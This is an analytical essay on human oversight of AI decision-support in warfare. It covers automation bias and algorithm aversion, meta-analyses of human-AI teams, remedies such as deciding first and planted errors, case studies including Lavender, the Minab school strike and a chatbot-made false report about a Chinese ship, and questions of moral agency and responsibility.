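Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people reject automated advice they have good reason to rely on. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Its Aegis combat system had correctly identified the airliner as a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military one.

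The reason for the crew's error is less certain. The 2026 West Point paper describes them as rejecting the system's output, but the 2024 review, which has the same lead author, suggests that they failed to recognise what it showed. Distrust and confusion call for different remedies. The review also quotes a Navy training manual that warns sailors about faulty identification equipment, but the manual dates from 1991, so it can't explain a decision made in 1988.

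The West Point study probably overstates how much its participants distrusted AI advice. It counts cadets as rejecting correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of them, which gives roughly 520 rounds with advice. The paper counts 516, so its total seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was already right had nothing to change, but would count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in a first answer.

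Stronger evidence of aversion comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. Its two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel and used a close replica of a real military targeting system. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants were strongly averse to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, but explanations reduced the aversion.

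This is the largest of these military samples, and it counts against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a machine recommends. But refusing an AI-recommended strike is a mistake only if the strike was justified, and an army may want its soldiers to be reluctant to kill civilians on a machine's recommendation. People may also be more careful in an experiment than late in a night shift, after many such decisions. The experiment doesn't establish what happened to human review in Gaza and Iran.

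Automation bias and aversion to machine advice can exist in the same headquarters. People tend to blame harmful actions more than harmful inaction, so an officer might hesitate over a machine's proposal to strike but readily accept the absence of a warning. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the US Air Force will need new doctrine, training and permissions to make its people comfortable with AI agents. If those measures raise trust in good and bad advice alike, they will replace aversion with automation bias.

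### Are teams better than the machine alone?

The results of single experiments depend heavily on the task, so it helps to look at many together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did much better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is the difference between two groups in standard deviations), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

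Combining people with AI beat either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One experiment in the collection shows both patterns with the same design. On fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. On pictures of birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the machine, which means a high c and a low w in the formula.

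The combined loss might have been limited to older AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. But *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's update to their 2024 analysis, suggests that the problem has persisted with generative AI. It draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). AI agents did nearly all of the searching and data extraction, and the team checked only 30 papers at each step. The −0.35 figure also rests on 171 of 1,955 measurements, because most studies never tested the AI alone.

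Neither analysis is about military staffs, and the results vary widely between experiments. Still, the analyses undermine a common argument for keeping a human in the loop, that a person plus a machine must be at least as good as the machine alone. In the 2024 analysis, combinations lost accuracy when people chose between fixed options but seemed to do better when people created something. This suggests that software may fit better in drafting courses of action, which is closer to creating something, than in approving them, which is closer to choosing between fixed options.

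### Making people think first

The simplest remedy is to have officers decide before they see the machine's advice. The experiments with aircraft, drones and the war dilemma all had participants decide first, and many still changed their minds after seeing the advice. None of those experiments had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so they can't show how much deciding first helped. A written first decision at least leaves a record, so if the engineer wrote down the southern bend and now supports the north, the commander can ask why.

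The time required depends on how much the officer has to decide. Writing down a preferred site and one reason takes a minute or two. Drafting full plans by hand took crews about 19 minutes in the DASH 3 trial, so requiring that every time would cancel most of the time the software saves.

Deciding first is one type of cognitive forcing. Other types delay the advice, show it only on request or make people state why it might be wrong. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, reviews earlier research and concludes that forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do in tasks with a single decision. But it also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing methods failed, especially among participants who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

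People also dislike cognitive forcing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, describes earlier work in which users often found the most effective methods frustrating or cumbersome. Tired staff might well click through them. Asking a one-minute question before the choice of site adds little delay, but asking it before every traffic decision on the bridge would take hours, as would approving each decision.

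### Explanations, evidence and displayed doubt

Explanations have a mixed record. The 2024 meta-analysis found that they had no significant effect on team performance. The 2026 update linked them to larger gains over people working alone, although that comparison can't show that explanations caused the larger gains. Five studies with 731 participants, also cited in *AI Watchdog*, may help reconcile these results. In those studies, explanations reduced overreliance only when using them to check the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

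An officer at the river can check a dated photograph of the bank in seconds, but a paragraph about why the southern bend is best might take as long to verify as a new plan. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to judge whether they could rely on an AI's verdict about a factual claim, giving them up to five minutes per claim. Participants overwhelmingly named the underlying documents as the most useful information, but they used the documents less when the AI also gave a written explanation. A fluent summary may therefore draw attention away from the photograph, so it might be better to show the photograph first.

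The evidence also has to be easy to access. In earlier research that Warren and colleagues cite, people who received links to sources opened at least one only 22–28% of the time. Their own experiment gave every participant access to the documents on the same screen, so it can't show how much the documents improved decisions.

Displaying uncertainty had no significant effect in the 2024 meta-analysis either. A confidence figure is useful only if it tends to be lower when the machine is wrong. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and flags 200 as doubtful, including 80 of the wrong ones. Staff who spend two minutes on each flagged item can examine those 80 errors in under seven hours, while checking every recommendation would take more than 33. The other 20 errors become harder to catch because an unflagged item looks safe. Checking a few unflagged items at random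 would reduce that risk and show whether the flags work.

### Planted errors, training and separate jobs

A headquarters could measure its own w by planting known errors in its software's output during exercises and counting how many the staff accepts. None of the experiments above tested this as a remedy. There is reason to expect it to help, because Lyell and Coiera found that people made fewer errors of this type when a system's accuracy varied. Officers who had recently caught a software error would probably look harder for the next one, though they might do so only when they suspect a drill.

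The measurement needs more planted errors than a headquarters might expect. If officers accept 14 out of 20 planted errors, their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Reviewing 20 items at 90 seconds each takes half an hour, so an army could repeat the test in several exercises and combine the results. Planting errors during a real operation would be reckless, because a false bridge rating might reach a driver.

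Training is the usual recommendation, but the Patriot case shows that its content matters. Crews who practise reacting quickly to correct alerts learn to trust alerts. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users, with new tests when a system changes. They contrast this with Tesla's 2023 recall of two million cars, in which the company changed the driver-assistance software and sent drivers a text summary they could ignore. The West Point results are encouraging, but they can't show how many hours of training a staff would need or how long the benefit would last.

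Dividing the work may do more than improving the final check. In the 2026 meta-analysis, teams in which people and AI handled different parts of a task tended to do better when compared both with people alone and with the better of people or AI alone. This correlation comes from exploratory analysis, and the 2024 version had only three such experiments, with no significant gain. But the idea makes sense for a hybrid framework. Instead of asking an officer to approve the software's estimate of the southern bank, the brigade could always send an engineer to test the ground. That might take an hour, but it would catch a bad estimate even if no one on the staff doubted it.

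## What happened to human review in recent wars

Experiments on how often people accept bad advice can't show what a headquarters does in a real war. A few cases from Gaza and Iran give some idea, because in each one people were supposed to supervise what a machine produced. Much of the evidence comes from unnamed officials, and governments have disputed some of it or kept their own findings secret.

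### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Keating (2026) summarises the reporting in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writing that personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" in the early days of the war, despite evidence that the system was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

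One of the officers who spoke to +972 described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers said nobody had to examine the raw intelligence behind the marking. The error rate came from a manual check of several hundred marked names about two weeks into the war, after which the army approved much wider use.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Neither the military nor the officers dispute that analysts used the database, but they disagree about whether its output worked as a target list and how much checking followed. Both accounts could be partly true, because the military described its rules and the officers described what they did.

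If the officers are right, checking that a target was male could hardly have caught Lavender's mistakes. The officers said these included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name, and any man in these groups would pass the check. If Lavender marked 1,000 people and 100 of them were not militants, the staff would approve nearly all of those 100 as targets, and the final list would be about as accurate as the machine's.

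Reviewing 1,000 names at 20 seconds each takes less than six hours. At ten minutes each, it takes 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 analysts. A large army can find 21 analysts, so a shortage of time on this scale would result partly from choices about how many targets to approve and how many people to assign.

The 10% figure is also a poor measure of civilian deaths, since a bomb that kills a correctly identified militant at home may kill the family too. The officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The army replied that it assesses every strike individually and does not attack when the expected harm is excessive. If such an allowance existed, it was a form of upstream authority that an analyst with 20 seconds per name could not realistically question.

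### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab. Frankel calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war (*A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, 2026). A UN mission counted 157 dead (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026), and Bloomberg counted at least 123 children among the dead. The US military has not officially acknowledged responsibility (The Yeshiva World, *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*).

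American forces were using the Maven Smart System to help choose targets that day. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the US and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. Maven's role in the campaign is therefore much better established than its role in this strike.

The main account of the school strike is a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. Erfan (2026) summarises its findings in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter. The officials said that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI contributed to the strike. The newsletter's headline blames only AI, which its own text doesn't support. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported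 that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

That recommendation doesn't show that the software malfunctioned, because a correctly working system could have recommended the site if Maven's records described it as military. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the war largely did what their programmers intended, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails*, analysed the strike in March as an intelligence failure, and that explanation still fits the later reporting best.

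Armies made the same kind of mistake long before they had such software. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. By the US government's account, its databases still listed the embassy at an old address, and an intelligence officer's doubts about the target did not stop the strike. Warnings may also have gone unheeded before the Minab strike. According to a Wall Street Journal report, translated into Russian in ИноСМИ's *Обо всем знали* (2026), the Pentagon had been warned about inaccurate data, and an analyst's remark was ignored.

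The public still does not know what the reviewers saw or how long they had. Investigators began an independent inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By July, lawmakers were demanding the findings, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October, when the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, since Maven is a decision-support system, but this is an outsider's opinion, and it does not establish whether that person had any way to discover that the site was a school.

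A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but each target could have had a longer review, because many people can work at once and a staff can prepare the targets for an opening day weeks ahead. The pace of the first day could matter a lot if the staff added the site to the list at the last minute, but it is a poor excuse for using old imagery if they had weeks to prepare. The unpublished inquiry presumably established which of these happened.

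The Pentagon had also cut staff whose job was to look for civilians. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that a 2022 strategy called for mapping civilians' locations in real time before an attack, and that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year. They were speaking about American operations in general, but a current map of civilians is an obvious way to correct an outdated record of a school.

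Since the strike, Palantir, which makes Maven, has upgraded it to recheck the underlying intelligence before recommending a target, according to Keating. US Central Command has tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence. These changes address the right problem, but how much they help depends on what the software checks the intelligence against. If it rereads the same old record, it will repeat the mistake and make it look better supported. Comparing the record with a recent image could reveal the mistake. Even a simple non-AI rule that flags every target with no recent image might have helped at Minab.

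The changes also came after most of the bombing. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, says that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. It criticises the lack of any rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. A pause after Minab would have been too late for the children there, but the two allies went on to strike about 12,000 more targets in the first month. If one in every 1,000 of those targets had a similarly bad record, that would mean 12 more mistaken strikes. An audit could have looked for such records. The drawback is that a pause would have given Iran time to move its forces or hide its weapons.

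It is unclear whether Maven generally makes strikes safer or more dangerous for civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early use of military AI in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased after the technology arrived, with no evidence that the technology reduced harm. The US had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began, so the software may not have caused the increase. The finding is a better argument against claims that AI targeting has already proved more humane than for the claim that Maven increased harm.

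### The report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the Iran war, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed this on 18 September in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). One of CNN's sources called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said the episode "almost started a war".

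CNN reported that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo manifest (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the cargo was nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, and commanders began preparing to intercept the ship. Military aircraft were already in the air, and two sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board.

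The operation stopped because officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. It is less clear why they looked. A rule that someone must check the evidence before any boarding would be much more reassuring than a check that happened only because one sceptical officer had time to do it.

This account depends entirely on four unnamed people. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that Central Command did not immediately reply and that CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying. The claim that the episode nearly caused a war is one source's judgement. China might have answered a boarding with a diplomatic protest, and nobody can test what it would have done.

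The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the error a hallucination, meaning that the chatbot made up its conclusion. The chatbot may instead have misread an ambiguous cargo entry. The difference matters for prevention because someone can reread the entry behind a misreading, but a made-up claim has no source to find.

Keating considers the case a textbook example of automation bias. That may well describe the analyst, who had the manifest intelligence and apparently accepted the chatbot's reading of it, but it fits the commanders less well. They received a document in the usual format and seem not to have known that a chatbot had reached its main conclusion, so they were trusting an analyst. Training them to be more sceptical of AI wouldn't have helped unless someone had also told them where the conclusion came from.

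Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a war-gaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always left out the uncertainty in their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see where the data came from. A hasty analyst's report used to look hasty at least some of the time, but software can now give weak analysis the same polish as strong analysis, so readers lose a clue they may have relied on without noticing.

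CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before, and that the military has no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes. Schuler reports that different organisations use different systems and safety procedures. An officer who receives a report from another command may therefore not know what checks it has passed.

### Faster warnings for aircrews

The most favourable account of AI in the Iran war comes from Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of US Air Force Special Operations Command, who testified to a Senate committee on 12 May (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). On the first day of the war, a small team realised that Reaper drones and other aircraft were at risk from Iranian threats. Top-secret intelligence could help them avoid those threats, but people needed 20 to 30 minutes to get it to a cockpit or a drone's ground station.

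The team used AI "bots" to convert the relevant data to a lower classification, Secret, and send it to the aircraft in two to three seconds instead of 20 to 30 minutes. In the longer time, a drone flying at 200 miles an hour covers 67 to 100 miles, so a warning might arrive after it had passed the missile battery. In three seconds, it covers less than a fifth of a mile.

Conley said the command had data indicating that the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" over 60 days, but Seck's account includes no count. A count would be hard to make because it requires knowing which aircraft Iran would otherwise have shot down. A crew that turned away from a battery might have been safe anyway, because the battery was switched off or would have missed. Conley also had an interest in making the tool look good to a committee that oversees the military's budget. The time saving is easier to believe, since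 the team could measure it directly.

Conley described the people as "on the loop". Nobody can properly review a message in three seconds, so human control had to come mostly from decisions made beforehand about which data the bots could release and in what form. This hybrid design suits the task well because crews still decide how to respond, and if a warning is false, they usually lose only some time and fuel.

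The tool could still reveal a secret source by releasing too much detail, or drop a caveat and so present a suspected battery as a confirmed one. A crew used to prompt warnings might also make an error of omission by assuming that an empty screen means a safe route. A useful audit would therefore compare the warnings with the threats that crews met, including those that produced no warning.

### Which designs would have caught the errors

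All four cases had people in the process, but they could see and check very different things in each. The table shows what the sources report about each case.

| Case | What the reviewer saw | Time available | What the reviewer could check | Where the error entered | Main type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender | A name marked as a militant | About 20 seconds, according to one officer; the army says analysts examine each target independently | Mainly the person's sex, according to the officers | The marking of the person | Too little time, and deference |
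| Minab | Reportedly, a site that Maven recommended | Not public | Not public | Old intelligence and imagery | Stale data |
| Chinese ship | A standard-looking intelligence report | Enough to launch aircraft and prepare a boarding | The underlying intelligence, once officials asked for it | The chatbot's account of the cargo | Hidden sources, and deference by the analyst |
| Aircraft warnings | A threat warning in the cockpit | Two to three seconds for delivery | The release rules, in advance | No error reported | None reported |

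Requiring a person's approval would have added little in the first three cases, because people were already approving the decisions. Witnesses warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

The error about the ship is the easiest to catch, and a dialectical design would probably have caught it early. Vasileiou and colleagues propose that every machine-made argument link to its source. Under that rule, the claim about nuclear components would have needed a line in the manifest or an intercept to support it. The analyst would have had nothing to link to if neither existed, and a reader could have asked what else an ambiguous entry might mean. The officials who stopped the operation made much the same check by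 hand, when the aircraft were already flying. A ship moves slowly enough that an extra hour of checking at the start would rarely matter.

A hybrid framework could have helped there too, by requiring every report to state which conclusions came from AI. The label alone would be weak protection, because readers will stop noticing it if most reports soon carry one, and they would still need the link to check the claim.

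Minab is a harder case because the error was in the data, so a machine critic using the same old records would probably have made it too. A list of protected places would also have failed unless someone had added the school, because an encoded rule against bombing schools works only for buildings recorded in the system as schools.

The better hybrid remedy is a checkpoint that stops a target when an assumption about it is no longer safe. Each target's record would include the date of the last evidence that the site was still military, and the software would hold back any target whose evidence was too old. If that stopped 300 of 1,000 targets, the staff would need 300 new images, and drones and satellites might not be able to supply them all before the attack. The commander would then have to postpone some strikes or knowingly accept the risk, which is a real drawback, but the decision would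 be made by someone with the authority to make it.

Mason's dialectical method could have worked at Minab if it had led someone to look at new evidence. The planners would have assumed that the site was a school instead of a military site, listed what they would then expect to see, and compared that list with a recent picture. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, which a staff with several weeks to prepare could manage.

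If the reported warning was specific enough to act on, though, what was needed at Minab was a rule that someone must answer a warning before the strike, not an artificial critic. Gerber's proposal that staffs write down their reasons for rejecting a challenge would at least have obliged someone to consider the analyst's warning.

For Lavender, as the officers describe it, neither approach would fit into 20 seconds. Nobody can debate a person's identity in that time, and a hybrid rule that a human must approve each target would have changed nothing. The army would first have to limit the number of targets to what its reviewers can handle:

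targets per day = reviewers × hours worked × 60 ÷ minutes per check

Twenty reviewers who each work eight hours and spend ten minutes on each check can complete at most 960 checks a day. They would also need the raw intelligence, since ten minutes with only a name and a score is hardly better than 20 seconds.

Commanders may resist such a limit because it restricts the main thing the software offers. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that militaries mostly use these systems to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Nearly nine months and more than 13,000 targets into the war, Iran was still attacking American forces and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively closed. This weakens the argument that an army can't spare ten minutes to check each strike,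 though it doesn't show that fewer strikes would have worked better.

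## Moral agency and responsibility

Some critics object even to correct machine recommendations because they are concerned about moral agency, the capacity to understand an act as right or wrong, choose it and answer for it. One argument is that a commander who approves a machine's plan hasn't really chosen it. Others are that officers lose their skill at judging, that the wrong person takes the blame when something fails, and that killing becomes too easy. These arguments are independent, since an army could keep its officers' judgement sharp and still blame a lieutenant for a fault in the software.

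### Does the person who approves still choose?

The first argument runs like this:

1. A person makes a moral choice only if they can see the main alternatives, understand what each would do to people, and realistically pick a different one.
2. Decision-support software selects the alternatives and facts that reach a commander, who often has no time to look beyond them.
3. A commander who approves one of the software's options may therefore not have made the moral choice, despite having signed the order.

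Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that the human in the loop may be "ornamental". She uses the idea of distributed agency to explain this problem: the ability to decide and act comes from how people and machines work together, and neither has it alone. For example, an officer planning a brigade's route might ask for a faster plan, and the software might respond by replacing the route around a riverside town with one through it. The brigade would then drive through the town, although the officer never considered the townspeople and the software only followed a request for speed.

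Bode places such arrangements on a spectrum, from those that leave most of the decision to people to those that leave most of it to machines. Too much data, too little time and the wish to fight at machine speed all push towards the machine end. Bode draws on Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, who argue that systematic, routine procedures of this kind reduce the moral agency of the people who use force. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, an article from the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, compares the commander to a conductor who stays on the podium while others set the tempo and the score.

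Commanders may still make a moral choice when a machine shapes their options, since human staffs have always shaped them too. A brigade commander in 1944 chose among a few plans, drafted by staff officers who had their own preferences. If shaping the options were enough to remove the moral choice, hardly any general would ever have made one.

This defeats the simple version of the argument, but a major, unlike software, is also a moral agent who can notice that families are sheltering in the town, object to the route, or refuse to draft an unlawful plan. If an army replaces ten of the twelve officers in a planning section with AI agents, the commander may see more options, but only two people in the section are left who might object on moral grounds. The argument is therefore stronger against shrinking a staff than against giving a full staff another tool.

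The spectrum is also a little misleading, because the machine can gain influence without the person losing any. If the software shows that a school in the town is open, the commander faces a moral choice they would otherwise have missed. Bode accepts that these systems let people search more data than they could ever read, and suggests that machine influence may matter less when a system processes data than when it nominates targets.

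The term "agency" can also mislead here. Bode borrows from a school of social theory that counts anything that takes part in a process as a kind of actor. Even a locked gate would count, though nobody would hold it morally responsible. Distributed agency describes well how a decision came about, but it doesn't follow that the software shares moral responsibility for the decision.

The first premise suggests a practical test. During an exercise, an umpire could ask the commander to name a reasonable plan that isn't on the screen and have the staff work it up before the deadline. If the commander can't name one, or the staff can't finish it in time, the commander probably had little choice in approving the software's plan.

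### Judgement that grows with practice

The second argument is that years of using such tools may erode officers' own judgement. Clausewitz used the French term *coup d'œil* for a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and see what to do. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, stress that this ability is only partly innate and that officers develop it through education, experience and repeated practice in judging for themselves. If software supplies the judgement, officers lose that practice, and an army may end up with commanders who can neither manage without the software nor tell when it is wrong.

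In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, draw on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters morally in a particular situation and act well on it. Aristotle thought people become just by doing just acts. By the same reasoning, they argue, an officer who routinely accepts machine recommendations without thinking is forming a habit of deference. They call the resulting loss of practical wisdom moral deskilling.

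Moral deskilling, unlike automation bias, can cause harm even when the software's advice is good. Suppose the software recommends going around the town in fifty exercises in a row, and is right every time. The staff makes no mistakes, but nobody on it has ever had to weigh speed against the lives of the townspeople. If the network fails during the fifty-first crossing, they will have to make that judgement for the first time while under fire.

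The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60–80% of the time, even when the recommendations were demonstrably wrong. The estimate for West Point cadets who received wrong advice was far lower, at roughly 8%. Acceptance rates also measure reliance on only one occasion, and someone who defers once may be just as capable afterwards.

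de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, points out that most research on AI-assisted decisions takes place in single sessions, so it can't show whether people keep their skills. The studies that de Jong discusses are suggestive at best. Goh and colleagues gave doctors access to a language model that was better at diagnosis than they were, and the doctors' own diagnostic reasoning didn't improve. But failing to gain a skill isn't the same as losing one. Fernandes and colleagues found that AI improved people's performance while making them overconfident about their accuracy, which might stop them from noticing a decline.

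Riedl and Bogert's study of chess players is more relevant because it followed people over time. Players improved or stagnated depending on how they chose to use feedback from AI. This suggests that the same tool could improve one officer's skills and weaken another's.

Armies don't seem to be collecting the missing evidence. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* found little sign that the Pentagon was acting to keep users' judgement sharp, or even monitoring the effects of AI on them. A former senior military official suggested that the rush to deploy the tools might be why. The harm could also be slow to appear. Today's colonels learned to plan by hand, so any loss would probably show up first among officers who never learned to, and they may not command brigades for another fifteen years. An army could test for it sooner by giving two groups of junior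 officers an unaided planning problem at the start and end of a year, with only one group using the software in between.

Software can give officers more time for hard judgements, which is one reply to this argument. But a staff may fill the saved time with more taskings instead, as the Air Force crew did in May 2026. De Jong expects the same problem in civilian workplaces, where organisations that reward speed will have trouble justifying tools that make people stop and think.

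An army can require officers to practise without AI. Ringquist and Thompson want officers to learn staff processes both with and without it, partly because they will sometimes have to work without it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat propose that commanders keep written accounts of their reasoning, practise challenging it, and maintain a fallback that doesn't depend on computers. If a brigade runs two of its eight planning exercises a year without software, an officer on a two-year posting gets only four unaided attempts, so these exercises should include the choices that matter most. Officers learn more about right and wrong by choosing between a route through a town and a detour than by drawing up a bridge timetable by hand.

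Junior officers probably need this practice most. De Jong suggests that withholding advice may help novices learn to reason for themselves but may only annoy experts who can already evaluate it. De Jong also warns that people can come to depend on prompts to reflect, and may stop thinking critically when the prompts disappear. This is a good reason to run some exercises without software instead of relying on prompts.

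Ringquist and Thompson acknowledge that someone who routinely ignores a tool that would improve their decisions may lack prudence, which is also a virtue.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

An army with skilled commanders would still have to decide who answers for a mistake. The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the responsibility gap its name in a 2004 paper on machines that learn. Applied to command, the argument is:

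1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for a harm only if they had some control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. Software that learns from data can produce recommendations whose failures nobody who designed, operated or authorised it could have foreseen.
3. Software can't answer for anything itself.
4. For some harms, therefore, no person can fairly bear responsibility.

In 2019, Madeleine Clare Elish, whom Bode also cites, described a related problem called the "moral crumple zone". The nearest human takes the blame for a system they did not control. This protects the system and the people behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by collapsing in a crash.

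A responsibility gap leaves nobody to blame, but it can easily lead to a moral crumple zone, where the wrong person is blamed. After a disaster the public wants someone held responsible, and the operator's name is in the log. Suppose a lieutenant has ten seconds to approve fire on a building that the software marks as a machine-gun post, and the building turns out to be a clinic. An inquiry could stop at the lieutenant, who approved the strike, even though the brigade commander set the ten-second limit and the developer designed a map on which a building with no record looks the same as an empty one.

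Senior leaders can also avoid blame by saying they knew or controlled too little. Filler calls this a "moral car wash" in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter published by a US defence institute in Hawaii. This practice concentrates blame on the people at the bottom and dilutes it at the top.

In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a US defence official says that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, not the software. The official is right that the software isn't responsible, but names the operator first and doesn't mention the company that built the tool. This might start to create a moral crumple zone, in which the operator takes the blame for the system's failures. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that President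 Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI also places accountability within the military chain of command, rather than with outside regulators.

A gap in responsibility can arise even if the software's behaviour can be explained. According to Washington Technology, an Anthropic official's main worry was that the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists. The company also had no way of knowing how the military was using its tools, and learned only afterwards that they had helped to plan the January 2026 raid into Venezuela. If only the developer knows a tool's limits and only the commander knows how it is being used, each can truthfully claim not to have foreseen a failure. The gap then comes from how they shared information, since together they could have foreseen the failure.

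That supports Filler's reply that institutions create accountability gaps by choice or negligence and can close them by assigning responsibility beforehand. Developers would answer for design limits and biases they could have foreseen, operators for their judgement in context, commanders for authorising the system's use, and states for the laws and institutions that govern it. The table applies this division to the clinic, with a different possible cause in each row.

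| What went wrong | Who should mainly answer |
|---|---|
| The map showed buildings with no record as empty, and ordinary testing would have revealed it | The developer |
| The lieutenant had a clear picture of patients outside the clinic and time to look at it, but approved the strike | The lieutenant |
| The commander allowed ten seconds per target when the situation permitted ten minutes | The commander |
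| The army bought the tool without testing it or giving users a way to report faults | The state, and the officials who approved the purchase |

Several of these could be true at once, in which case several people should be held responsible. This makes an inquiry harder, but it does not justify blaming only the lieutenant.

Military practice already holds people responsible for more than their own actions. Filler gives the example of a ship's captain who is asleep when a negligent crew causes a collision. Under US Navy Regulations, the captain is still responsible because responsibility comes with command. This seems fair because she accepted that responsibility in advance and had the authority to train the crew and set the rules for waking her.

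Those conditions also imply that it would be unfair to assign responsibility in advance to a commander who, unlike the captain, has to use a tool, can't find out how it fails and has no power to turn it off. Naming that commander beforehand would only create the crumple zone before the accident. Filler would require commanders to understand when a system is and isn't reliable before they delegate lethal action to it. An army could make this a formal step in which a named officer receives the test results, questions the developers and has the right to refuse the tool.

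Records also help, though Filler warns against confusing traceability with accountability. Investigators may be able to reconstruct a decision better from a good log than from an exhausted officer's memory. The log can show that a lieutenant pressed "approve" after nine seconds, but investigators still have to ask who allowed the lieutenant only ten seconds to decide.

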